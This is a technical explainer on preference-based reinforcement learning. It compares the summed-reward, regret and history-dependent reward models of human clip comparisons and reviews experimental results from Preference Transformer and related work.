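# Regret or history-dependent reward: two explanations of why summed reward fails to predict human comparisons of behaviour

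## Background: comparing clips by summed reward or by regret

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer agent from people's comparisons of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that gives the agent a number at every step, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total. For many tasks, nobody can write a good reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and an agent trained on a rough formula often scores well without doing what people want. The paper's alternative is to show a person two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and ask which is better. A program fits a reward function to the answers, and the agent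 trains on the fitted reward. This method belongs to a wider family called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is also used to fine-tune chatbots.

Fitting a reward to human comparisons of clips requires an assumption about how what people value affects which clip they choose. The usual assumption is that they are more likely to choose the clip with the higher summed reward. People's choices often depart from this assumption, and researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that what a person values at one moment of a clip depends on what happened earlier in it. The other is that the person values each step on its own, but judges a clip by how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. Distinguishing these explanations requires exact definitions.

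### States, rewards and values

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each transition (a state, the action taken there and the state that follows). Many versions add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the regret model, mostly omits discounting and assumes that tasks have terminal states, after which the agent can earn no more reward. The formulas below do the same.

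Under the Markov restriction, what happens next and the reward the agent receives depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says this makes the state "a sufficient summary of the past". A reward that meets this restriction is a Markov reward. A history-dependent reward, which some papers call non-Markovian, also depends on earlier events that the current state does not record. Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on what the state includes. Suppose a courier robot gets a bonus at the customer's door only if it has already collected the parcel. The bonus is a Markov reward if the state includes both the robot's position and whether it holds the parcel, but it is history-dependent if the state includes only the position.

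A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state. Three quantities describe how good things are under optimal behaviour. The state value V*(s) is the total future reward to expect from state s if the agent takes the best actions from there on. The action value Q*(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent first takes action a, wise or foolish, and takes the best actions only afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference between them:

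A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, defines advantage for any policy as the benefit of taking one action and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. No action can improve on an optimal policy, so A* is zero for a best action and negative for every other. Its size is the expected reward lost by taking that action.

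The example throughout is an agent on a road, some number of cells from a goal. Each move takes it one cell nearer or one cell farther and has a reward of −1. The task ends at the goal. The best plan is to walk straight there, which takes d moves from distance d, so V* at distance d is −d. At distance 5, a move towards the goal has an action value of −1 + (−4) = −5, the same as V*(5), so its advantage A* is 0. A move away has an action value of −1 + (−6) = −7, so its advantage is −2, because the agent wastes one move and needs another to undo it. The reward is the same for both moves, but A* is lower for the move away.

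### From scores to choices

A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions, that a person sees as a clip. A preference model is a rule that gives the probability that a person prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. The models at issue here all work in two stages. They first give each segment a number, its segment score, and then turn the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function:

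P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of first − score of second)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. An equivalent form of the rule is the exponential of the first score divided by the sum of both exponentials. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives the formula above. Statisticians call the rule the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and psychologists know it as a case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

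The rule allows for noise in people's choices, and the amount depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, every gap between scores doubles, and the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scoring clip rises. Some papers add a separate "temperature" parameter to control the noise, but Knox and colleagues point out that rescaling the rewards has the same effect.

Fitting infers the reward function from people's answers. The program starts with a guess at the reward function, computes the probability that the preference model gives to each answer, and adjusts the guess to make the joint probability of all the answers as high as possible. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and in practice the program does it by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the individual probabilities. Confident errors add the most to this loss: an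 answer given a probability of 0.98 adds about 0.02, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.02 adds about 4. Researchers can also use the loss to compare preference models, by holding a known reward function fixed and checking which model gives the lower loss on people's answers.

The logistic rule and the loss work equally well with any numerical segment score, so they don't determine what that score should be.

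### Partial return, the standard score

Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by the sum of its rewards, which later papers call its partial return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) credits them with making this choice popular, and their results explain why others copied it. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, it taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. Part of the sum's appeal is its simplicity. To score a clip, the program adds up its current estimates of the rewards for the transitions in it, without needing to know how the environment works or what the best behaviour would be.

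Later discussions tend to leave out some features of the original model. It assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people slip even when one clip is far better. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.98 to about 0.93. The model used no discounting, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in the clip something happens. People could call two clips equal, which the program recorded as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them, in which case it discarded the pair. The two clips generally began in different states, which the paper acknowledges as a complication, and this becomes important once a judge takes the starting position into account.

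The contractors who gave most of the answers had written instructions to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For the Atari games, the instructions also asked them not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. These are close to instructions to judge by partial return. Without them, people might well have considered where a clip was heading.

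It is unclear whether they obeyed. On the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues observed that people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, whereas the game rewards the passing itself. Marklund and Van Roy find a sign of the same habit in another remark from that paper, that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that high reward typically follows. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the remark concerns robotics runs with 1,400 comparisons, all supplied by a program, while the human runs stopped at 700. The program always picked the clip with more true reward, so human foresight cannot have produced the effect there.

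Partial return has remained the default. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still describes it as the assumption in most of the literature, and *UBP2* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to ask for, uses the 2017 formula almost unchanged. Other recent work uses advantages instead. *PAWS* (2026) scores segments by summed advantage, on the ground that this better reflects how people evaluate behaviour that unfolds over time. Contrastive Preference Learning, as described in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), uses a discounted sum of optimal advantages to learn a policy directly from the comparisons, without first learning a reward function.

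### Regret

These alternatives arose from the objection that partial return ignores where a clip begins and ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash, so the partial return is 0. In the second, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape, so the partial return is negative. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip, even though the car is about to hit the wall.

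Their proposal keeps the logistic rule and changes the score. The regret of a segment is the negated sum of the optimal advantages of its transitions:

regret = −[A*(s0, a0) + A*(s1, a1) + … ]

Each term is the expected reward lost by taking one action instead of a best action, so regret is zero when every action in the segment was a best action and positive otherwise. A segment's score is its negated regret, so the segment with less regret is the more likely choice. Christiano and colleagues mention an earlier method with a similar idea, by Aaron Wilson and others in 2012, which assumed people were measuring an agent's distance from an unknown target policy.

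When each action has only one possible result, regret takes a form that is easier to picture. In such a deterministic environment, the value of an action is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Write r0 for the reward of the first transition and r1 for that of the second. The first action's regret is then V*(s0) − r0 − V*(s1), and the second's is V*(s1) − r1 − V*(s2). Adding them makes V*(s1) cancel, since it occurs once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The same thing happens at every intermediate state of a longer segment, and what remains is

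regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

The first term is the most reward the agent could have expected when the clip began. The bracket is the most it can still expect in total after the clip, which is the reward already collected plus the most it can expect from the state it ended in. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues explained these quantities to participants in a driving game. They called V*(start) the "best possible score from start" and regret the "opportunity cost", the least amount of money the driver lost by taking this route instead of the best one.

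Turning the signs round gives a quantity with its own name, the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

This equals negated regret when moves are deterministic, so the two then make the same predictions, but they differ when chance plays a part, as the lottery ticket example below shows.

In one clip on the road, the agent walks from distance 5 to 4 to 3. In another, it walks from 5 to 6 to 7. Each clip contains two moves with a reward of −1 each, so both have a partial return of −2, and the partial-return model puts the chance that someone prefers the walk towards the goal at 0.50. The walk towards the goal has a regret of −5 − [−2 + (−3)] = 0, while the walk away has a regret of −5 − [−2 + (−7)] = 4. Adding the advantages of the two moves away, −2 each, and reversing the sign also gives 4. With this difference in regret, the regret model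 puts the chance that someone prefers the walk towards the goal at 0.98. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show a two-dimensional version with the same partial returns and regrets, and say they suspect their readers share the preference that regret predicts.

The exact value of 0.98 matters little, because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If each move subtracted 0.5 from the reward, the gap in regret would be 2 and the prediction 0.88. The 0.50 is the same at any scale. The important difference is that regret predicts a definite preference and summed reward predicts none.

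Regret includes the start value to account for clips that start at different distances from the goal. Suppose one agent walks from 9 to 8 to 7 steps from the goal, and another from 3 to 4 to 5. The second agent walks the wrong way but finishes nearer the goal. A judge who added the end value to the partial return but ignored the start value would score the clips −9 and −7, and would prefer the bad walk with a probability of 0.88. Regret is 0 for the good walk and 4 for the bad one, as before. Knox and colleagues thought it plausible that people do ignore the start value, and they tested a model of that kind, which they call expected return, alongside their own.

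### When the models agree, and what chance does

Partial return and regret give identical predictions when moves are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and both end in terminal states. In the formula, V*(start) is then the same for both segments and cancels, and V*(end) is zero because there is no future reward at a terminal state, so the comparison depends only on the partial returns.

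These conditions all hold when a person compares two complete chatbot replies to the same prompt and the model treats each reply as a single action that ends the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most fine-tuning of language models has this single-step form, in which the differences between preference models effectively disappear. The dispute concerns behaviour that takes several steps and clips that end before the task does. The two walks from distance 5 have the same start and deterministic moves, so summed reward and regret compare them differently only because the clips end at distances 3 and 7, short of the goal.

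The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 with a probability of one in a thousand, and the task ends after the draw. The expected winnings are 1, so buying has an action value of −1. Not buying has a value of 0 and is the best action. Buying therefore has an advantage of −1 and a regret of 1, whether or not the ticket wins. The table lists the three possible clips with the two walks.

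| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 5→4→3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk 5→6→7 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Buy no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a ticket and lose | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Buy a ticket and win | 998 | 998 | 1 |

Partial return and change in expected return both predict that people will almost certainly prefer the winning clip to the one in which the agent keeps its money. Regret predicts that they will prefer the clip in which the agent keeps its money, with probability 0.73. Many readers will find it odd that regret also predicts indifference between a winning ticket and a losing one. It does so because the agent made the same poor decision both times.

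The gap between change in expected return and negated regret is luck. For a single transition, luck is the reward plus the value of the state the agent reached, minus the action value, which is the return expected beforehand. Change in expected return is the advantage plus this luck. The winning buyer has an advantage of −1 and luck of 999, so the change in expected return is 998. The losing buyer has an advantage of −1 and luck of −1, so the change is −2. Averaged over all the tickets, luck is zero. Regret leaves out the luck in every transition, so it measures only the quality of the decision.

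Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat change in expected return and regret as separate models for this reason, and illustrate the difference using a road map with tunnels. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another one picked at random, and one exit has a sheep on it, which ends the trip with a penalty of 50. Change in expected return predicts a preference for the vehicle that ended up better off, while regret predicts a preference for the one whose decisions were better. The researchers do not regard either as simply the right way to judge. Comparing outcomes can teach a learner that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and comparing decisions can teach it that one should not buy the ticket, so a learner with both kinds of answer knows more than a learner with one.

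### What regret requires of the judge

A person must know a good deal for their choices to follow the regret model. Knox and colleagues name three assumptions of this model, and the summed-reward model shares only the first, that choices follow the logistic rule.

One is that people can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare this to the assumption, common in work on learning from demonstrations, that a human demonstrator performs the task nearly optimally, and they grant that it will hold less well where the judge has less expertise. Under the logistic rule, the judge must also have some sense of how bad each mistake was in order to rank two flawed clips. This takes no effort on the road, but even a strong chess player can fail to do it in some positions.

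Assmus and colleagues argue that a judge who can estimate optimal advantages must understand what is worth having, how the whole environment responds to actions, and what the best policy would be. They assume only that the judge can guess how well the agent in the clip will do if it continues in the same way. Marklund and Van Roy have a related concern, that judges may hold mistaken beliefs, and they replace V*(end) with the judge's own estimate of what will follow. They call the resulting score bootstrapped return.

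The remaining assumption is that people judge the decisions in a clip rather than outcomes that depend on luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending partly on their training and the wording of the question. They suggest that when people judge by outcomes in a task that involves chance, the deterministic formula for regret (the change in expected return with the sign reversed) would describe their judgements better than the general formula. They also expect people to deviate from any simple model, including their own.

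Partial return seems to demand less of the judge, who needs to know only what each step in the environment is worth. But it strangely requires people who know more than that to ignore what they know. Someone who can see that the car is about to hit the wall has to score the clip as though the wall were not there.

Knox and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, write both partial return and regret as a sum of one number per transition, which is the reward for partial return and the optimal advantage for regret. Such a score is additive, meaning that a given transition contributes the same number wherever it occurs in the segment. (Discounting changes this slightly, since it shrinks later contributions.) With a history-dependent reward, what a transition adds to the score can depend on what came before it. Christiano and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that the reward might depend on the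 whole sequence of observations when the agent cannot observe everything, and the reward in their Atari experiments took four consecutive frames as input.

When partial return fails to predict which clip people choose, there are two ways to repair the standard model. One is to keep the rule that people add up reward, but let the reward at each step depend on the steps before it. The other is to keep a reward that depends only on the current step, but change the rule people use to judge a clip.

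## Reward that depends on history, and the evidence offered for it

A reward depends on history if the same recorded transition can earn different rewards depending on what came before it. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) write such a reward as a function of every observation and action up to the present.

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a key in cell 0 and a door in cell 4. Each move has a reward of −1. Entering cell 4 ends the task, and adds 10 if the agent has already picked up the key. If the state records only the agent's position, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 has a reward of 9 with the key and −1 without it, so the reward is history-dependent. As with the courier's parcel, also recording whether the agent holds the key makes the reward Markov. People want the same thing from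 the agent either way, so a claim that their rewards depend on history is partly a claim about what the state records.

If the state records enough of the history, reward no longer depends on anything outside the state. Kar and colleagues point out that an agent whose state stores the complete history can do anything a history-dependent policy can do. But such a state can become very large. With two possible moves at each step, there can be about a million histories after 20 moves, whereas recording whether the agent has the key takes only one extra bit. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the smallest sufficient memory for planning problems with a fixed end. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan that could follow, and they stay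 equivalent after any further step they have in common. In the corridor, if only the reward still to come counts, this sorts the histories that end in a given cell into at most two groups, those with the key and those without.

The agent needs this memory too. In cell 2 the best move is towards the door if the agent has the key and towards the key if it doesn't, so no rule based on position alone gets both cases right. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns from one rating per complete run. They note that when reward depends on history, the best policy may too. In practice they suggest searching only policies without memory, because including policies with memory often makes the search intractable in long tasks.

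### The past, and the weight of each moment

The standard model assumes that reward is Markov and that people give every moment equal weight when they add up the reward in a clip. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) rejects both assumptions, though a person could violate only one of them.

Suppose someone watches a walking robot and gives 0 to a smooth step, −1 to a wobble and −3 to a stumble, whatever came before. One clip has a stumble and three smooth steps, which sum to −3, and another has four wobbles, which sum to −4. With equal weights, the first clip scores higher. But Kim and colleagues cite psychological work on how strongly people respond to remarkable moments, and someone who responds this way might count the worst moment three times. The scores are then −9 and −6, so the second clip scores higher. The reward here is still Markov, and only the weights are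 unequal. In the corridor example, every move counts equally, but the reward for reaching the door depends on the past. Weights can also depend on what comes later, because a wobble is the worst moment of a clip only if no stumble follows it.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart from choices alone, because any rule for scoring clips can be written as an equally weighted sum of history-dependent rewards. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the score of the clip so far. Regret can be written this way, and so can a rule that counts the stumble three times. The idea that reward depends on history therefore cannot be tested until someone limits the dependence, for instance to a memory of one bit.

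### Four combinations

History dependence and regret change different parts of the standard model, so a person's judgements could involve both. Regret is still well defined when the reward depends on history, because one can add the history that the reward depends on to the state and compute V* and A* on the larger state.

Two comparisons in the corridor show the effect of each change. In the first, both clips show an agent walking from cell 2 to the door, but only one agent holds the key. In the second, neither agent holds the key, and one walks from cell 2 to the key while the other walks from cell 2 to the door. A Markov reward that depends only on position has to give the door a fixed bonus, here 10. The table gives the probability of preferring the first-named clip.

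| Reward | Score | To the door with the key, over the same walk without it | To the key, over to the door, both without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, position only | Partial return | 0.50 | below 0.01 |
| Markov, position only | Regret | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| History-dependent | Partial return | above 0.99 | 0.50 |
| History-dependent | Regret | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The last column gives regret under the history-dependent reward. From cell 2 without the key, the best plan takes six moves and then earns 10, so the start value is 4. Walking to the key has a partial return of −2 and leaves 6 still to be earned, so its regret is 0. Walking to the door also has a partial return of −2, but it ends the task, so its regret is 6. Someone who wants the door opened with the key would presumably agree with the bottom row. Neither change to the standard model produces this result on its own.

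The first row is Christiano and colleagues' model, and the second is Knox and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues use the model in the third row with unequal weights added, and mention combining it with regret only as a direction for future research. There are also other scores. For example, Assmus and colleagues place their own model between partial return and regret.

### A hidden state that builds up as the judge watches

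A specific form of history dependence comes from Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They suppose that a hidden state h accumulates while a person watches, and that the reward at each step depends on it:

score = R(s0, a0, h1) + R(s1, a1, h2) + …, where each new h = δ(old h, s, a)

The hidden state h starts at a fixed value, and the function δ updates it after every step. In the corridor, h is a single bit, and δ switches it on when the agent reaches cell 0. Fitting the model means learning δ and R together.

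Early and colleagues give two readings of h. It may be a feature of the environment that the person can see but the state omits, like the key. Or it may be a feature of the person, such as a mood set by earlier events or a bias in how people combine moments into an overall verdict. A designer can deal with the first kind by recording more about the environment, but the robot's sensors can't detect the second. It is also less clear that an agent should learn to satisfy a judge's bias than that it should learn to fetch the key.

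They learned the hidden state with long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. One of their five simulated tasks is similar to the corridor but two-dimensional. A treasure zone gives no reward until the agent has visited a key zone, and the state holds only the agent's coordinates. On this task, a Markov network, which uses only the current step, predicted total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, against 0.36 to 0.49 for three LSTM designs. The hidden state of the best design separated runs with the key from runs without it. Across the tasks, agents trained on the true reward but without the hidden state performed poorly, as expected if the best policy needs memory.

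No people took part in these experiments. A program labelled each run with a number, its total reward, using reward functions that the researchers had deliberately made history-dependent. The results show that a network can recover a hidden state when the reward depends on one. Finding out whether human judgements also depend on one requires human labels.

### Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues collected such labels. Their model scores a segment of H steps as

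score = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wH·rH

where the reward r at each step may depend on that step and all earlier ones, and the weight w may depend on the whole segment, including what comes later. If the rewards ignore the past and the weights are all equal, this reduces to the standard model.

A transformer computes the rewards and weights. Its attention layers let each step draw on information from other steps, in proportions that depend on their content. The first layer is causal, meaning that each step can draw only on itself and earlier steps, and that layer's output for a step determines the step's reward. The second layer is bidirectional, so each step can also draw on later steps. In this layer, the attention each step gives to all H steps sums to 1, and a step's weight is the average attention it receives. The weights therefore sum to 1, which makes the score a weighted average of the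 rewards. If the weights are equal, the score for clips of equal length differs from partial return only in scale.

Training uses the same cross-entropy loss on human choices as the standard model, with segments of 100 steps, or about three seconds of video. To train an agent, the program feeds in the last 100 steps and uses the final reward r as the reward for the current step, without using the weights directly. This input excludes anything that happened more than 100 steps ago, so the reward could not take into account a key picked up early in a long task.

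The experiments cover three groups of simulated tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker must move forward. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. Each agent learned offline, from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, with an algorithm called implicit Q-learning (IQL). For AntMaze and locomotion, a score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. For Robosuite, the score is the percentage of successes. The table shows average scores for agents trained with each of three reward models, all fitted to the same human labels, and for agents trained with the benchmark's own task reward.

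| Tasks | Markov network | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robosuite | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The researchers acted as the human judges because they wanted labels from people familiar with robotics. They answered between 100 and 1,000 queries for each dataset. They also compared the finished agents without knowing which was which, and preferred those trained with the transformer.

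In a further demonstration, Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to teach the simulated hopper to do two backflips in each jump. Christiano and colleagues had taught it to do single backflips with a summed reward, but an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn the double backflip. Kim and colleagues argue that the reward must depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed. This is their paper's most direct evidence for memory, because the history dependence is part of the request. It shows that people can want something whose reward depends on history, but it provides little evidence about whether they judge an ordinary walk through a maze that way.

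### Does the lead come from history?

Kim and colleagues attribute the transformer's higher scores on AntMaze to its ability to capture long-term context and critical events. The scores support this only indirectly, because they measure how well the trained agent performs the benchmark's task. A fitted reward can make an agent's learning easier without describing people any better, so a model of human judgement should be tested on whether it predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

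In one later experiment, the reward model that better predicted human choices produced a slightly less successful agent. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a transformer that processes states and actions as separate streams before combining them. On a task in which a robot arm closes a window, the agent trained with this model succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for the agent trained with a Markov network. Yet on 50 further pairs of clips, the transformer's predictions correlated more closely with the human choices. This correlation is the right measure, and it favours a model with access to history. But the result comes from one task and a small sample, and on the other three tasks in the same test the rival was Preference Transformer, which also uses the history.

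The LSTM results fit poorly with the history explanation. An LSTM can use everything that has happened in the clip, yet in Kim and colleagues' experiments it gained only four points over the Markov network on AntMaze. That gain came entirely from one of the four datasets, and the LSTM did worse than the Markov network on the two large mazes and on Robosuite. Zhao and colleagues, who used 100 human comparisons per task, found that the LSTM did worse than the Markov network on average in AntMaze, locomotion and Meta-World tasks. On Meta-World, the Markov network, the LSTM, Preference Transformer and two cut-down versions of their own model all averaged between 62 and 64 per cent, while their full model reached 73. Four of the five networks that had access to the history gained nothing from it, which suggests that the design of the network matters at least as much as its access to the past.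 Zhao and colleagues argue that LSTMs are poor at learning long-range dependencies. That may be right, but in that case the comparison is between network designs. The comparison also can't show which of the two changes to the standard model helped, since Kim and colleagues' transformer has both history and unequal weights, and their LSTM has history with equal weights.

A test using labels with no history dependence is more damaging. Kim and colleagues also trained the models on labels from a script that always chose the segment with more summed task reward, which is Markov. On AntMaze, the Markov network averaged 26.3, the LSTM 39.0 and the transformer 50.0. The transformer led the Markov network by 24 points, compared with 29 on human labels, so most of its lead appears even when the labels are known to follow the standard model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses the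 history to produce a better-shaped reward, one that guides the agent more usefully towards the goal. This is plausible, but an advantage in training agents is not evidence about how people judge behaviour.

On the locomotion tasks, by contrast, the transformer and the Markov network were almost level with scripted labels, at 80.1 and 79.6, but the transformer led by 21 points with human labels. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, fitted a Markov network to the same human labels with more careful tuning, and also trained it on shorter pieces cut from the labelled segments. Its score rose from 11.6 to 70.2 on one hopper dataset and from 57.8 to 103.0 on another. It averages 87.8 on the locomotion tasks and 79.7 on Robosuite, ahead of the transformer's published results on both. The earlier gap on these tasks therefore came mostly from how well the Markov network had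 been trained, rather than from something in human judgement that it could not represent. Hejna and Sadigh did not test AntMaze.

The agents in the main experiments chose actions from the current state alone. When Kim and colleagues gave them some history, the previous step's predicted reward, the transformer's AntMaze average fell from 49.4 to 37.8. This is weak evidence against history dependence, because one number is a crude summary of the past and, as the researchers point out, IQL and its settings were designed for agents without memory.

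Kim and colleagues also report that their own choices often disagreed with the script's. In one example, the script selected the clip in which the robot was nearer the goal, but the human preferred the other because the nearer robot had flipped over. A Markov reward can penalise a robot for being upside down if the state includes its orientation. So the disagreement shows that the task reward leaves out something people care about, which need not depend on history.

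None of these experiments fitted regret as a rival explanation of the labels. This is a serious omission because the judges were instructed to mark down a robot moving away from the goal even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other clip, and regret could also produce that judgement. Zhao and colleagues did include Contrastive Preference Learning, the regret-based method that learns a policy directly. It averaged 28.1 on AntMaze, between the Markov network at 17.3 and Preference Transformer at 41.1. However, Zhao and colleagues had removed its usual first stage, in which the policy learns from the task reward, so that every method would start from preferences alone. The method also trains its agent differently from the others, so its score does not show whether people judge by regret.

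### Later comparisons on crowd workers' labels

For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics compared clips from many of the same tasks. The researchers fitted a Markov network and a transformer modelled on Kim and colleagues' design, then trained agents with three offline algorithms. With IQL, the algorithm used in the earlier work, the two models scored about the same on AntMaze (55.9 for the Markov network and 56.1 for the transformer), and the Markov network scored higher on locomotion (73.3 to 69.1). The transformer did better with the other two algorithms, leading by 13 points on AntMaze with conservative Q-learning and by 20 on locomotion with TD3BC.

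The researchers conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, and suggest that it picks out key events much as people do. But all three algorithms used the same human labels, so differences in human judgement can't explain why the transformer leads with some algorithms and not others. On AntMaze with conservative Q-learning, its lead was even larger, at 16 points, when the labels came from a script that followed the task reward.

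Later work has not settled on sequence models (networks that read the whole clip). Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, fit a group of Markov networks and average their normalised rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Markov networks did badly on many simulated manipulation tasks even with 1,000 preference labels, and that replacing them with Preference Transformer did not solve the problem.

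Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Zhao and colleagues, report the strongest recent results for sequence models in *PrefMoE*. Using the crowd workers' labels from *Uni-RLHF*, they compared a Markov network with the sequence model from *PrefMMT*. The Markov network averaged 25.6 on two AntMaze datasets, compared with 48.6 for the sequence model. On locomotion, the averages were 60.7 and 77.4. They argue that a step in a maze can be judged only in the context of the whole path, including where the robot is heading and how efficiently it is getting there. Someone judging regret would also look at heading and efficiency.

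These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Four of the studies used IQL to train agents on the same large maze, with the same recorded behaviour.

| Study | Labels | Markov network | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers' own | 24.3 | 42.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 from Kim and colleagues | 8.1 | 18.2 (Preference Transformer), 41.0 (their own) |
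| *Uni-RLHF* | Crowd workers | 49.9 | 44.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | 6.4 | 36.8 |

The last two rows use crowd labels from the same source, yet the Markov network scores 49.9 in one and 6.4 in the other. This gap is wider than any in the table between a Markov network and a sequence model. A Markov network does well on this maze in *Uni-RLHF*, although Yuan and colleagues say that no amount of cleaning up the labels could make up for the missing context there. As with the locomotion tasks, much seems to depend on how each team trained its baseline.

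Yuan and colleagues also found that some of the misfit comes from disagreement between people, rather than from history or regret. Their model contains several reward networks, called experts, and blends them in different proportions for different clips. With labels from 100 workers, going from one expert to four raised the locomotion average from 77.4 to 84.3. With the same number of labels from only 10 workers, the extra experts made almost no difference. When researchers pool many people's answers, a single summed reward may therefore fail to predict some choices simply because workers have different standards. The window-closing task fits this reading, since Yuan and colleagues report almost no disagreement among its judges and the plain Markov network produced the best agent there.

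## Which misfits regret can explain and which it cannot

Regret can explain a misfit between summed reward and people's choices if the researchers fixed the reward in advance or fitted it under tight restrictions. It cannot explain the misfit if they had plenty of data and allowed any reward for any transition when fitting, because a summed-reward model with that much freedom can reproduce every prediction of the regret model. Knox and colleagues published the central step of this argument in 2023. The division into cases, the road examples and the interpretation of the AntMaze labels are derived from the published definitions, not from experiments.

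### How a fitted reward absorbs regret

The argument runs as follows.

1. Under the regret model, a clip's score is the sum of A*(s, a) over its transitions.
2. For a given environment and a given Markov reward, A*(s, a) is one fixed number for each state and action. It does not depend on what came earlier in the clip, on what comes later, or on the transition's place in the clip.
3. The summed-reward model also adds up one number per transition. If nothing restricts the reward, the fitting can give each transition any number at all.
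4. The fitting can therefore give each transition its A*, and the summed-reward model then predicts the same probability as the regret model for every pair of clips.

The program and the loss are the same whichever way people judge, so only the researchers' assumption makes them call the fitted numbers rewards.

On the road, every move has a true reward of −1. If people judge by regret, the fitted reward is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away. The walk from 5 to 3 then scores 0 and the walk from 5 to 7 scores −4, so the probability of preferring the first is 0.98, the same as in the regret model. In the conference version of the paper, Knox and colleagues add a pair of walks that start in different places but end in the same one. On the road, these could be 7→6→5 and 3→4→5. Both have a partial return of −2, and the fitted rewards again add up to 0 and −4. We therefore could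 not tell from the quality of the fit that people had judged by regret.

The answers do not fully determine the fitted numbers, because adding a constant to every reward changes the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount. Rewards of 1 and −1 would therefore fit as well as 0 and −2. Knox and colleagues met this problem when they fitted a separate number for every state and action to simulated regret-based choices on 30 random grid maps. To determine the constant, they included clips that continued past the end of the task, where the reward is 0 by definition. With these clips, the highest fitted number in each state moved closer to its true value of 0, and more data moved it closer still, but it did not reach 0.

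For deterministic moves, the formula for the regret of a single action, with its sign reversed, connects the two kinds of number:

A*(s, a) = reward + V*(next state) − V*(current state)

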